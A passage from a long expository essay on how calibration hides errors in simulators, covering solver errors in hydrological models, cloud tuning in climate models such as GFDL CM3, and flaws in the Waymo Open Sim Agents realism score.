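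Optimisers that climb the local slope also do poorly on a rough surface. Kavetski and Clark started one such optimiser from 100 random points for each model of the Mahurangi basin. For FUSE-060, 70 per cent of the runs ended near the best achievable score with implicit Euler, compared with fewer than 5 per cent with fixed-step explicit Euler or explicit Heun. Most of the failed runs stalled on the rough surface without reaching a true local peak.

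Explicit Heun did no better because it has the same weakness as explicit Euler when the step is long, even though its error shrinks faster as the step gets shorter. In the fast-draining store above, it multiplies the storage by 1.6 each day, so the store gains water without any rain.

### Equal scores, different parameters

Hydrologists had known for decades that their calibration surfaces were rough, and had responded by building better optimisers. Shuffled Complex Evolution, which Duan and colleagues introduced in 1992, maintains a population of parameter sets spread over the whole range and regularly mixes them, so it seldom gets stuck on a minor peak. When Kavetski and Clark applied it to the Mahurangi models, each model's scores were similar under every time-stepping scheme, and the fitted flows were nearly identical. A hydrologist with only the explicit program and this optimiser would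 have had a good fit and no sign that the solver was faulty.

The parameters behind those fits were very different. In FUSE-060, calibration with explicit Euler estimated the maximum amount of water that the upper soil can hold at about 50 mm, give or take 10. Calibrating the nearly exact solution of the same equations to the same data gave about 500 mm, give or take 50. The simulated amount of water in the upper store also depended markedly on the numerical scheme, even where the simulated flows agreed.

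Kavetski and Clark explain this by noting that the truncation error changes with the parameters, so calibration can settle on values where that error offsets a mistake in the model's equations. In the companion paper, Clark and Kavetski (2010) report that the errors of fixed-step explicit schemes were routinely much larger than the models' structural errors over vast regions of the parameter space. With some parameter sets, the model performed adequately only because the two kinds of error happened to cancel, which hydrologists call getting the right result for the wrong reason.

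The best scores under the bad solver were ordinary, so they did not reveal the problem. The artifact changed which parameters achieved the best score, but did not raise that score above what an accurate solver could reach. Looking for suspiciously high scores, as Goodhart's law might suggest, would therefore not have exposed it. More flow data from the same conditions would not have helped. A more sophisticated way of sampling the parameters would not have helped either, because a sampler uses only the scores that the program returns.

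The tenfold difference in soil storage is one of the most striking examples in the study, and not every parameter changed that much. But when Kavetski and Clark fitted another model, FUSE-070, to all 12 American basins, the fixed-step explicit schemes generally gave parameter distributions very different from those of the reference.

Implicit Euler was a good substitute for the exact solution for finding influential parameters or running an optimiser, but it was less dependable for interpreting the fitted values physically. In three of the models, its fitted parameters were also far from the reference values, although the simulated storage was similar. In a fourth model, FUSE-092, the storage differed too.

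### Performance in other years

A modeller who cares only about river flow might still accept the wrong parameters if the predictions hold up. Kavetski and Clark tested this by calibrating the models on the years 1980 to 1990 and then running them on 19 separate years from 1961 to 1979. For each year they calculated how much further each scheme was from the observed flow than the nearly exact solution was:

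loss of accuracy = ‖q_obs − q_scheme‖ − ‖q_obs − q_exact‖

In the French Broad, the wettest of the American basins, explicit Euler lost clearly more accuracy on average than implicit Euler. In the Guadalupe, the driest, the differences were smaller, and explicit Euler sometimes did better than the exact solution by chance. In one of the worst failures, during a storm on the French Broad in May 1973, explicit Euler added an error of 5 mm per day in the model FUSE-092, while implicit Euler added 0.1 mm.

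These results are consistent with the explanation that calibrated parameters compensate for solver error. Truncation error depends on the rain and the current storage as well as on the parameters, so parameter values that offset the error under one set of conditions can fail to do so under another. This happened with the small store above, which matched every dry day but missed the wet one.

Testing on held-out years therefore gave some protection, because the weather changed while the solver stayed the same, but it gave less in the dry basin. The results would also have been hard to interpret without a second solver for comparison. Even the nearly exact solution missed the peak of the 1973 storm, so a modeller with only the explicit version could easily have blamed the equations or the rain gauges for the entire error.

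### The case for keeping the solver as it is

Many hydrologists have kept using simple solvers, partly because a small solver error seems hardly worth fixing when the rest of the model is so poor. *Numerical troubles in conceptual hydrology* (Kavetski and Clark, 2010) opens with the question "Why worry about numerics given so many other problems?" and points out that the rainfall data often come from a single gauge well outside the basin, so their error can be large.

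This argument depends on solver errors being small, but those that Clark and Kavetski measured were often larger than the structural errors. Solver errors are also much easier to remove than gaps in the rainfall record, since that takes a change to the program and no fieldwork. Shortening the explicit time step is an inefficient way to remove them. In some of Clark and Kavetski's tests, an adaptive scheme working from daily steps was at least as accurate as a fixed 15-minute step and nearly ten times as efficient.

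A second defence treats the solver, the time step and the parameters as one calibrated package. On this view, the fitted soil storage is a setting that makes this program predict the river, not a measure of real soil, and the program should be judged on its predictions. La Follette, Teuling and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical daemons of hydrological models are summoned by extreme precipitation*, consider it an open question whether a model should solve its own equations faithfully or just predict well. They give the example of a town deciding whether to advise evacuation before a flood, where an accurate forecast matters more than a correct solution of imperfect equations. They also note that modellers have deliberately used numerical diffusion, the smearing that a coarse scheme introduces, to represent physical diffusion.

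Kavetski and Clark concede that even fixed-step explicit schemes can give satisfactory results if the sole aim is to fit the observed flow, although finding the parameters is harder and takes more computing time. But they reply that hardly anyone has only that aim. Users want predictions for weather outside the calibration record, and those were the predictions that got worse. Scientists also interpret the parameters, compare them between basins, and use them to estimate values for rivers without flow records. A parameter that partly reflects a solver's error is of little use for any of these purposes.

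A user also cannot safely change one part of such a package. Kavetski, Fenicia and Clark calibrated four models of a small basin in Luxembourg at time scales from 30 minutes to three days. They found large spurious trends in the fitted parameters, caused partly by unreliable time stepping. A value fitted with a daily step may therefore be wrong for an hourly one, even though the basin has not changed. Deliberate numerical diffusion has the same limitation, but the modeller knows what the error stands in for and can keep the step fixed.

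The evacuation example also supports the package view less than it seems to, because solver errors tend to grow with the rain. La Follette and colleagues ran the same eight schemes through simulated storms of different strengths. For five-day storms at 2.5 per cent of world-record intensity, explicit Euler had a median normalised error of more than 4 per cent relative to a nearly exact solution. At 25 per cent of the record, the error rose to more than 30 per cent. These figures come from parameter sets spread over the whole plausible range, not from calibrated ones, so they do not give the forecast error of a calibrated model. They suggest, however, that a calibration dominated by ordinary weather is poor evidence of how the package will behave in the kind of flood the town needs it for.

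The third defence is equifinality, the idea that many different parameter sets, and even different model structures, can fit the data about equally well. The British hydrologist Keith Beven made the term central to the debate about calibration. In a 1992 paper, Beven and Andrew Binley proposed giving up the search for a single best set. Instead, the modeller samples many sets, rejects those that fit badly, and makes predictions with all the acceptable ("behavioural") ones, giving more weight to those that fit better. A modeller who works this way would not be surprised that two solvers lead to different parameters with equal scores.

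Kavetski and Clark do not claim that a better solver eliminates equifinality. With implicit Euler, up to about 35 per cent of the optimiser runs for FUSE-060 still ended at lesser peaks, which suggests that the equations and data themselves allow several competing fits. But Kavetski and Clark argue that solver errors may explain many of the difficulties that led hydrologists to adopt methods of this kind. A bad solver also distorts which parameter sets count as acceptable. It can accept sets that fit only because errors cancel, and reject sets that would fit well with an accurate solver, which averaging over the accepted sets doesn't restore.

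The two estimates of soil storage in FUSE-060 illustrate the difference. If 50 mm and 500 mm described the basin equally well, calibration with either solver should have allowed both values. Instead, each solver gave a fairly narrow range that excluded the other value. These ranges depend on the assumption that errors are independent and normally distributed, which Kavetski and Clark themselves call restrictive. Beven's approach would probably give wider ranges, which might overlap, but each solver would still distort the scores differently.

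### Solvers in newer models

Simple solvers were still common a decade after these papers. In a small survey of 12 popular hydrological codes, La Follette and colleagues found that eight offered only fixed time steps. The most common method among those eight was close to explicit Euler but updated the processes one after another instead of all at once. The survey did not cover published results, and La Follette and colleagues expect that most users would notice and discard a wildly unstable run. However, a user would miss the compensated errors in Kavetski and Clark's study.

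The same question arises again with differentiable models, which combine a conceptual model with machine learning. In *When ancient numerical demons meet physics-informed machine learning* (Song, Knoben and colleagues, 2024), a neural network estimates parameters for HBV, a long-established conceptual model, from the climate and landscape of 671 American basins. Training adjusts the network to match simulated flows to observed ones. Earlier versions of this model used explicit daily steps and calculated evaporation, runoff and other processes in a fixed order. Song and colleagues replaced this with an implicit Euler scheme that solves for all the water stores together.

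With the new solver, the median Nash–Sutcliffe index barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72, but the typical error in low flows fell from 0.074 to 0.048 mm per day. The share of flow from groundwater, which was not a training target, also agreed better with separate estimates across the basins, with the correlation rising from 0.76 to 0.83. The solver may not account for all of the improvement, because the new version also let one more parameter vary from day to day.

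Song and colleagues had expected the parameters to shift as much as in the 2010 study, but the changes were only moderate. They attribute this to using a single network for all 671 basins, which leaves little freedom to tune the parameters to the solver's errors in any one basin. Sharing a network plausibly guards against this local compensation, but it helps less against an error that acts in the same direction in many basins, and some parameters that had been close to their upper limits with the old solver did decrease with the new one. The implicit version takes roughly five to ten times as much computing time, so Song and colleagues suggest developing a model with the faster solver and finishing the training with the implicit one.

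Vrugt, Frame and Bollman (2026), in *Reclaiming First Principles*, also use a better solver. They calibrate conceptual models with exact gradients, which measure how the score changes with each parameter, and calculate these gradients alongside the stores using an adaptive solver. The gradients hardly changed when they switched to other solvers, including explicit Euler with a step one-hundredth as long as the interval between observations (about 14 minutes for daily data). This is reassuring about reasonably short steps, but the test does not cover the full-day explicit step that caused the trouble in Kavetski and Clark's study. With a step that long, an optimiser using exact gradients would efficiently find the wrong parameter values, because the solver's errors would still distort the score.

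The package view has become ordinary practice elsewhere. *INDEQS* (2026), which predicts river discharge with neural differential equations, compares solvers and step sizes by validation error and training time, much as a developer would choose the size of a network. Below a step size that depended on the solver, shorter steps made training slower and reduced the error little or not at all. This is a sensible way to choose a solver for prediction, and it is a good sign that the error levelled off. But the FUSE models showed that two solvers can have the same error while the stores behind the predicted flow behave differently.

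## A climate model tuned to past warming

Climate modellers face a problem similar to the hydrologists', on a larger scale. A global climate model solves the equations of motion for air and water on a grid with points typically 25 to 300 kilometres apart, and most clouds are much smaller than that. The model therefore represents clouds with parameterizations, simplified formulas that estimate the combined effect of small-scale processes on a whole grid cell. Many of their parameters, such as the average fall speed of ice crystals across a cell, have no directly observable counterpart. Modellers call the calibration of these parameters tuning.

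### Tuning to the radiation balance

The most common tuning target is the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) puts the absorbed sunlight at about 240 watts per square metre (W/m²). Nearly the same amount leaves as heat, and the oceans take up the difference of about 0.5 W/m². A model has to get this balance right because an error of 1 W/m² typically shifts its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C.

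Clouds are the obvious thing to adjust because their overall cooling effect, about 20 W/m², is uncertain by several watts. Changing it by 5 per cent moves the planet's energy balance by 1 W/m² without contradicting any measurement. If a modeller makes ice crystals fall faster, for example, the model has fewer ice clouds, absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. Modellers usually make such adjustments in the atmosphere model alone, with sea temperatures set to observed values, and then connect the ocean and check the temperature.

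Hourdin and colleagues report a 2014 poll of 23 modelling centres, in which 22 said they adjusted parameters to achieve properties such as this balance. Seventy per cent rated the net energy flow at the top of the atmosphere a decisive target, and 65 per cent frequently adjusted the formulas for cloud droplets and ice. But the balance is a single global number, and many combinations of cloud parameters produce it.

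### Three versions of CM3

*Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model* (Golaz, Horowitz and Levy, 2013) tested how much the choice of combination matters in CM3, a climate model from the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton. One of CM3's parameters is the droplet radius at which cloud water starts to turn into rain. A larger threshold delays rain and makes the model cloudier.

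The standard version of CM3 uses a threshold of 8.2 micrometres (µm). Golaz and colleagues built two alternatives, CM3w with 6.0 µm and CM3c with 10.6 µm, taking both values from other GFDL models. Each change upset the radiation balance, so they restored it by adjusting two other uncertain parameters. According to Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part five* (2017), which quotes the paper, one controls how quickly clouds lose water by mixing with the surrounding air, and the other affects how readily water condenses onto airborne particles.

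All three versions simulated nearly the same climate for 1981 to 2000. But when Golaz and colleagues ran each version five times from 1860 to 2005 and averaged its runs, the amount of warming over the twentieth century differed greatly between versions. Only CM3w came close to the observed warming of 0.53 to 0.59 °C.

The versions differed in how strongly their clouds responded to aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air. Aerosols make clouds more reflective and longer-lasting, which offsets part of the warming from greenhouse gases. This cooling varied by up to 1.2 W/m² between versions and was strongest in CM3c.

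Simple geometry suggests why the threshold matters so much. If a cloud contains N equal droplets per unit volume, they reach the threshold radius r when the cloud holds this much water:

water needed for rain = N · (4/3)πr³ · (density of water)

With 100 droplets per cubic centimetre, a cloud must hold 0.09 grams of water per cubic metre before it rains if the threshold is 6.0 µm, and 0.50 grams if it is 10.6 µm. If pollution doubles the number of droplets, the cloud must gain another 0.09 grams at the lower threshold and another 0.50 grams at the higher one. The same pollution therefore delays rain far more when the threshold is high.

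*Evaluating cloud tuning in a climate model with satellite observations* (Suzuki, Golaz and Stephens, 2013) compares the three thresholds with data on how rain forms in real clouds. *Process-oriented evaluation of warm rain process in global models with satellite observations* (Suzuki and Jing, 2017) describes the method, which combines a satellite radar that detects drizzle and rain with an imaging instrument that measures droplet size and cloud thickness. Grouping clouds by droplet size shows how the radar signal changes with depth as cloud droplets grow into raindrops. Researchers can calculate the same pattern from a model's clouds.

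| Version | Threshold | Twentieth-century warming | Match to satellite data on rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 µm | 0.57 °C | Worst |
| CM3 | 8.2 µm | 0.22 °C | Intermediate |
| CM3c | 10.6 µm | Essentially none | Best |
| Observed | | 0.53–0.59 °C | |

The two tests ranked the versions in opposite order. A modeller who had tuned the threshold to past warming would have chosen the version with the least realistic rain. GFDL did not do this. Science of Doom quotes a statement that nobody explicitly tuned CM3 to the temperature record, and Golaz and colleagues built the alternatives only after the model was final. Their experiment showed that such tuning was possible. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy concluded in a conference abstract, *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, that simulated twentieth-century warming is "to a large degree, tunable".

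Natural variability is unlikely to account for the gap between CM3 and the observations, since Hourdin and colleagues estimate that it typically changes a century's warming by only about 0.1 °C. But the satellite result doesn't make 10.6 µm the right setting for the model as a whole, because a version that simulates no warming must have a serious error somewhere. Suzuki and colleagues infer that the model contains compensating errors, though the two tests don't show where they are.

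### How errors cancel and return

Hourdin and colleagues give an approximate formula for warming under a gradually increasing forcing F, which is the change in the energy balance due to greenhouse gases, aerosols and other causes:

ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

Here κ measures how efficiently the deep ocean takes up heat, and λ, a negative number, measures how strongly the climate resists warming. The climate is more sensitive when λ is closer to zero. The denominator averages about 2 W/m² per degree across models, so a difference of 1.2 W/m² in F should change the warming by about 0.6 °C, which is roughly the gap between CM3w and CM3c.

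The formula also shows how two errors can cancel. Suppose a model exaggerates the cooling from aerosols and is also too sensitive. With invented but plausible numbers:

| | Greenhouse forcing | Aerosol forcing | κ − λ | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, real world | 2.7 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.85 °C |
| Past, model | 2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | 0.85 °C |
| Future, real world | 5.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 °C |
| Future, model | 5.0 | −0.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 °C |

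The model matches past warming because its forcing is too weak and its climate is too sensitive, and these two errors cancel. In the future, greenhouse gases increase while cleaner air halves the aerosol effect in both the model and the real world. This shrinks the aerosol error but not the sensitivity error, so the model overestimates the warming by almost a degree.

A 2007 study by Jeffrey Kiehl found that climate models with high sensitivity tended to have weak total forcing, so the models' simulations of past warming agreed better than their sensitivities would suggest. Hourdin and colleagues caution that the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models and has other possible explanations. It could arise without deliberate tuning, because a model that fails to reproduce past warming is unlikely to be published, which selects for models whose errors cancel.

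Errors also cancel between regions. In *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026) compared a newly tuned version of the American atmosphere model CAM6 with the standard one. The standard version simulated the heat emitted to space less accurately at individual latitudes, but its global average was closer to the observations. It simulated too much emission around 40° north, which partly offset too little elsewhere.

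### Errors from the time step

The compensating errors in CM3 appear to be structural, so a better solver would not remove them. But climate models also contain solver errors like those in the river-flow models, and tuning can hide these errors too.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and attributing time step sensitivities in present-day climate simulations*, measured how results depend on time step in EAMv1, the atmosphere component of a climate model from the US Department of Energy. By default, its main components exchange information every 30 minutes, and its cloud and turbulence calculations advance in five-minute steps. Wan and colleagues cut all the major time steps to a sixth of their default length, left the parameters unchanged, and simulated ten years with sea temperatures fixed to a recent average seasonal cycle.

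The overall effect of clouds on the radiation balance weakened by about 3 W/m², or 12 per cent, which is several times the 0.5 W/m² imbalance that modellers are trying to reproduce. In parts of the subtropics it weakened by 20 to 50 per cent. The more accurate calculation also increased the errors in most of the 20 or so quantities that Wan and colleagues compared with observations, and the deterioration was about as large as the improvement from the previous version of the model to this one. They conclude that tuning or other model errors had been compensating for the long time steps, and that the model would need retuning to regain its accuracy. The repaired waiting-time simulator had the same problem when it kept a rate fitted to the faulty code.

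Wan and colleagues then shortened different groups of time steps separately. Shortening the steps inside the cloud calculations, which they had reason to suspect because cloud droplets and turbulence change quickly, reduced high clouds. But most of the loss of low subtropical cloud came from shortening the longer steps outside those calculations, including the interval at which the cloud calculations exchange information with the rest of the model. A year later, Wan (2021) reported in *2021-08-05 All-Hands Presentation Meeting Notes* that two changes to this exchange had made the subtropical clouds much less sensitive to the time step.

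This is good evidence of a solver artifact in a tuned model, but less complete than the evidence from river models. Wan and colleagues did not retune the model with short steps, so the study doesn't show how far the parameters had moved to offset the error. Sea temperatures were also fixed, so it can't show how the error affects simulated warming.

### The argument over tuning

Modellers defend tuning mainly as unavoidable. Every parameter needs some value, and a model with the wrong energy balance drifts to the wrong temperature, which spoils most other aspects of its climate. Hourdin and colleagues accept that tuning compensates for errors and call this "probably unavoidable and desirable for current models". They point out that many models save computing time by not recalculating radiation at every time step. The resulting error can be several watts per square metre, while the balance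 has to be right to within a few tenths of a watt. But they also require the final values to be acceptable in studies of the individual processes. CM3w would have trouble meeting this condition, because its threshold is smaller than satellite observations support.

The fifth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which coordinates the simulations behind international climate assessments, did not require modelling groups to document their tuning. To address the remaining problems, Hourdin and colleagues asked groups to publish their tuning targets, state whether they had used twentieth-century warming, and report any parameter they had pushed to its limits. They also suggested releasing versions of a model that differ only in tuning, as the three versions of CM3 do.

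Critics object that disclosing an error does not remove it. *Climate model tuning*, a 2013 blog post by the American climatologist Judith Curry, highlighted the point that adjusting cloud parameters "involves a process of error compensation", much like the flux corrections of earlier models, which were artificial flows of heat or water that modellers added at the ocean surface to stop the climate drifting. Once a model is tuned to past warming, its match to that warming is also no longer an independent test. Modellers disagree about whether to use past warming as a target. In the 2014 poll, 35 per cent rated it very important or decisive, while 30 per cent would not consider it at all during development.

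Disclosure deals with part of the objection, because a reader who knows that a group tuned its model to past warming will not count the match as evidence for the model. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, for example, openly lowered its model's climate sensitivity from 3.5 to about 3 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide because the earlier version had warmed too much. Informal choices are harder to disclose. Every developer knows how much the world has warmed, and a group may stop adjusting a parameter once the simulated warming looks right. A list of targets also doesn't show which errors are cancelling. Finding those errors took satellite data on rain for CM3 and shorter time steps for EAMv1. These problems weaken the case for trusting a particular model's projection because it reproduces the past. They do not cast doubt on the warming effect of greenhouse gases, whose forcing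 is fairly well known.

### Tuning in 2025 and 2026

For CMIP7, the current round, groups fill in a standard record of how their models are built. *Essential Model Documentation (EMD)* (2025) describes this record as a high-level account that leaves further detail to cited papers. CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD* says the record includes grids, software components and the connections between them. To learn how a group tuned its model, readers will probably still need the group's papers.

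Much of the work follows the established pattern. A project report from DKRZ, the German Climate Computing Centre, describes a plan to freeze the ICON-XPP model's code, apply the final tuning, and then start the long preparatory simulations. One talk at an October 2025 meeting of EC-Earth (2025), a European modelling consortium, was about adding a temperature target to the consortium's tuning tool.

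Some groups replace a parameterization with a neural network. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) does this for cloud droplets and ice in the ICON model, which removes two of the usual tuning parameters, the efficiency of rain formation and the fall speed of ice crystals. The modellers still tune the parameters for turbulence, convection and cloud cover to the same observations as before, so those parameters can still compensate for the neural network's errors.

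Other groups use machine learning to search for parameter values. They train an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the climate model, on at most a few hundred runs and use it to try thousands of settings. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) used emulators to screen 10,000 settings for a model of a single column of air. The settings that scored best in the emulators also performed well in the model itself. But the targets were synthetic observations, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when the model's equations are wrong.

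To address that problem, Yang and colleagues tuned 34 parameters of a version of CAM6, starting from 100 runs. None of these runs matched the global averages of both the heat emitted to space and the heat trapped by clouds. Their method drops any target that almost no setting can match, after allowing for uncertainty in the emulator and the observations, whereas modellers usually tolerate a larger mismatch. It found two settings with smaller typical errors than standard CAM6 on every quantity compared.

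Yang and colleagues then loosened the rules by raising the permitted mismatch from 2 to 2.5 times the estimated uncertainty and making it harder for the method to drop a target. For the heat trapped by clouds between about 30° and 50° north, the new simulations agreed more closely with one another but were further from the observations. The cause was a single target, rainfall between 45° and 50° south, which the stricter rules had excluded. To fit it, the method had confined one parameter, the size at which cloud ice turns to snow, to a narrow range that made the simulated northern clouds less accurate.

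Dropping a target prevents this kind of compensation but leaves the mismatch in place, and the method doesn't show whether the equations or the solver caused it. All the runs used the same time steps, so an error from those steps would look like a structural error unless some parameter setting could offset it, in which case the fitted parameters would compensate for the error and hide it.

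## The Waymo realism score for simulated road users

In the river and climate models, calibration compensated for errors in the simulator. In driving simulation, the artifact can also be in the recorded data or the score.

Developers who test new self-driving software in simulation need simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians that react to it, and a way to measure how realistic these are. Replaying a recorded drive isn't enough, because the recorded cars keep to their old paths even when the new software brakes earlier or changes lanes. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public competition from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to build and evaluate such simulated road users.

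An entrant receives a map and about one second of recorded movement for up to 128 road users, and submits 32 rollouts of the next 8 seconds at ten steps per second. Waymo keeps the recording of what happened next. Waymo calls this a "distribution matching problem" on its *Sim Agents* page, but each scene has only one recorded future. The score therefore measures how probable that future is under the distribution of the 32 simulated ones.

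### From 32 rollouts to one number

Thirty-two rollouts are far too few to estimate the probability of a whole scene, which has thousands of coordinates. Montali and colleagues instead reduce each road user's movement to nine features. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe interaction with others: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether the road user collided. The last two are distance to the road edge and whether the road user left the road.

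Take speed as an example. One car's 32 rollouts of 80 steps contain 2,560 simulated speeds. The scoring program sorts these into bins and treats the share in each bin as a probability. It then finds the bin that contains the recorded speed at each of the 80 recorded steps. With invented numbers:

| Speed | Share of simulated speeds | Recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 m/s | 60% | 40 |
| 10–12 m/s | 30% | 30 |
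| 12–14 m/s | 10% | 10 |

The program averages the logarithms of the probabilities over the recorded steps and exponentiates the result:

exp[(40 ln 0.6 + 30 ln 0.3 + 10 ln 0.1) / 80] = 0.37

The metric repeats this calculation for every scored road user and every feature, averages over road users and scenes, and adds up the results for each feature using fixed weights. It also adds a small constant to each bin so that a recorded speed that falls in an empty bin doesn't get probability zero.

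This calculation treats the time steps as independent. It checks whether the car spent the right share of its time at each speed, but not when. A car that brakes and then accelerates can get the same speed score as one that accelerates and then brakes. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver would not lose points for doing something realistic a second later than the recorded driver.

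Even a perfect copy of the recording therefore scores less than 1. In the example, a simulator whose speeds fell into the three bins in the recorded proportions would score 0.38. No other histogram makes the recorded speeds more probable, so copying the recording gives the highest possible score, apart from the small effect of the added constant. On the competition's test scenes, copying the recording (the oracle baseline) scored 0.722, the best entry scored 0.645, and a simulator in which every road user keeps a constant velocity scored 0.287.

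The program scores collisions and departures from the road differently, because it records only whether each one happened at any point in a rollout. A car's collision score is essentially the share of the 32 rollouts that match the recording on whether the car collided.

Montali and colleagues gave these two features double weight "in the interest of promoting safety". Their weight has since risen to half of the score, as the New York University researcher Daphne Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*.

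| Feature | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| Leaving the road | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| Four motion features together | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Distances to nearest object and road edge together | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Time to collision | 9% | 10% | 5% |
| Running a red light | – | – | 5% |

Some of these weights are inferred from published scores, including those in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025). The 2023 column adds up to 99 per cent.

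### A bug in the scoring program

The first version of the score, V0, had a bug in the two features with the most weight, collisions and road departures. Road users often can't be tracked for part of a scene, so the data include a flag for whether each position is valid at each step. Waymo's *December 2023 Update* (2023) fixed how the program checked these flags for the two features and changed how the program treated invalid steps.

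The corrected version, V1, raised most collision scores, off-road scores and totals, according to Montali and colleagues. The simulated traffic had not changed, so the difference came from the scoring program, not the realism of the entries. Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page keeps the results from before 5 December 2023, which decided that year's competition. Any team that used V0 to choose between versions of its simulator was selecting partly on the bug, though the leaderboards can't show how much this affected the entries.

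Waymo has since switched to smoother estimates of speed and acceleration. It also now uses rounded capsules to check for collisions, instead of rectangular boxes, which have corners that a real car lacks. Old leaderboards still show their original scores, so totals from different years are not directly comparable.

### Testing the score with known answers

Cornelisse tested the score on traffic whose realism was already known, using PufferDrive, an open-source driving simulator with its own version of Waymo's scoring program. On scenes filtered to exclude recorded collisions and road departures, copies of the recording scored 0.820 and a random policy scored 0.454. The random policy therefore received more than half of the achievable score.

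Cornelisse then marked artificial collisions in the copied recordings, leaving everything else unchanged. One collision in every rollout cut the total from 0.82 to 0.57, but a collision at every time step of a single rollout barely changed it. This is because the yes-or-no rule counts a rollout with one brief touch the same as a rollout with continuous crashes. When every rollout has a collision, the collision feature falls from 1 to about 0, and the total loses the feature's whole weight of 0.25. When only one rollout has collisions, the other 31 of the 32 are still collision-free, so the total loses only 0.25/32, or about 0.008.

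The weights also let a simulator score well with unrealistic motion. PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* gives results for a policy trained by self-play, in which simulated drivers learn by practising against one another:

| | Total | Motion features |
|---|---|---|
| Copied recording | 0.832 | 0.606 |
| Self-play policy | 0.737 | 0.319 |
| Random policy | 0.485 | 0.214 |

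The self-play policy's total score is almost three-quarters of the way from the score for random movement to the score for the recording, but its motion score is only about a quarter of the way.

These problems would matter less if the recordings were accurate. To check, Cornelisse sampled 5,000 scenes from the training data and counted the recorded trajectories that the program classed as failures. On average, 4.2 per cent of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road. The count included only the road users that the dataset lists as prediction targets, whose tracks are less noisy than the rest.

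Cornelisse considers the collisions almost certainly labelling errors, because the data represent ordinary driving. The rate supports this, since a collision in 4.2 per cent of trajectories, each about nine seconds long, would mean that every road user hits something about once every three and a half minutes. The program counts a collision whenever the outlines of two tracked objects overlap, so a small error in position or size can produce a false collision when cars pass close to each other.

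The off-road events are harder to interpret. Liang's work with the same data describes vehicles in driveways and parking lots, which are outside the road network. Some of the 16.3 per cent may therefore be real movements that count as leaving the road on the map. The figure is poor evidence of how often drivers lose control of the car.

In a final test on 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse compared an exact copy of the recordings with a copy that had all collisions and road departures switched off. The second copy represents a driver who behaves just like a human but never makes these mistakes. It scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites this result, along with the exact copy's score of 0.82, as a reason to treat Waymo's score as a secondary measure.

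The direction of this result is sound, but the gap of 0.10 looks too large. Under the published formula, the flawless driver loses the collision weight only on the 4.2 per cent of trajectories with a recorded collision, and the off-road weight only on the 16.3 per cent with a recorded departure:

0.25 × 0.042 + 0.25 × 0.163 = 0.05

One possible reason is that the test included noisier tracks than the count did. Another is that PufferDrive had been averaging logarithms before exponentiating, whereas Waymo's program exponentiates first and then averages, according to a note on a correction to PufferDrive (Cornelisse, January 2026).

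The order greatly affects scores for rare events. Suppose a scene has eight scored road users, one of whom has a recorded collision that no rollout reproduces. If the program exponentiates first, the scene's collision score is 7/8, or 0.88. If it first averages the logarithms over all eight, using the small constant of 0.001 that PufferDrive adds for such events, the score is about 0.27. The paper that cites the 0.72 dates from December 2025, before the correction, so an artifact of the re-implementation may have exaggerated the penalty. The leaderboard rank is also approximate because it compares training scenes scored by PufferDrive with test scenes scored by Waymo.

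### Whether the score is proper

Cornelisse's flawless driver scored lower than a copy of the recording, but the copy had an unusual advantage because it already contained the recorded collisions in the right scenes. A real simulator doesn't have that information, so it has to assign a probability to a collision in each scene. The score is proper if it rewards the right probability, a property Gneiting and Raftery studied for forecasts.

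The following calculation is original and does not come from Waymo, Cornelisse or the other works cited here. Suppose an event, such as a collision, has a true probability of 0.2 in a certain situation, and the simulator produces it in a share q of its rollouts. The exponentiated likelihood is q when the recording contains the event and 1 − q when it does not, so the expected score is

0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

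The expected score is 0.68 at the true probability, q = 0.2, but reaches its maximum of 0.80 at q = 0. The simulator that scores best therefore never produces an event that happens one time in five. This is the improper linear score again. In general, a simulator maximizes the expected score by never producing the event if its true probability is below one half, and by always producing it if the probability is above one half.

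How far this applies to the full Waymo score depends on the order in which the program averages and exponentiates. Montali and colleagues average the logarithms over time and then exponentiate. *SceneDiffuser* (2024) specifies that the program exponentiates separately for each road user and then takes an ordinary average over road users and scenes. *ECoSim* (2026) gives the same order. Cornelisse also writes that Waymo exponentiates before the final averaging, although an automated summary on the same page describes the correction in reverse. If the program averaged the logarithms over all road users and scenes and exponentiated once at the end, it would rank simulators in the same order as the logarithmic score, which is proper.

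The result applies directly to the collision and road-departure features, which together carry half of the current weight. Each gives one yes-or-no outcome per road user, so there is nothing to average over time, and exponentiating the logarithm gives back the probability. Using 32 rollouts instead of an unlimited number hardly changes the expected score, because the score is linear in the share of rollouts.

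For speed and the other features with 80 steps, the result applies only in part. Consider the event that a car is moving slowly, again with probability 0.2, and suppose the 80 steps fall into n equal stretches. Within each stretch the car is either slow throughout or fast throughout, independently of the other stretches. The expected score is then

[0.2 · q^(1/n) + 0.8 · (1 − q)^(1/n)]ⁿ

and for n above 1 it is highest when q/(1 − q) = (0.2/0.8)^(n/(n−1)).

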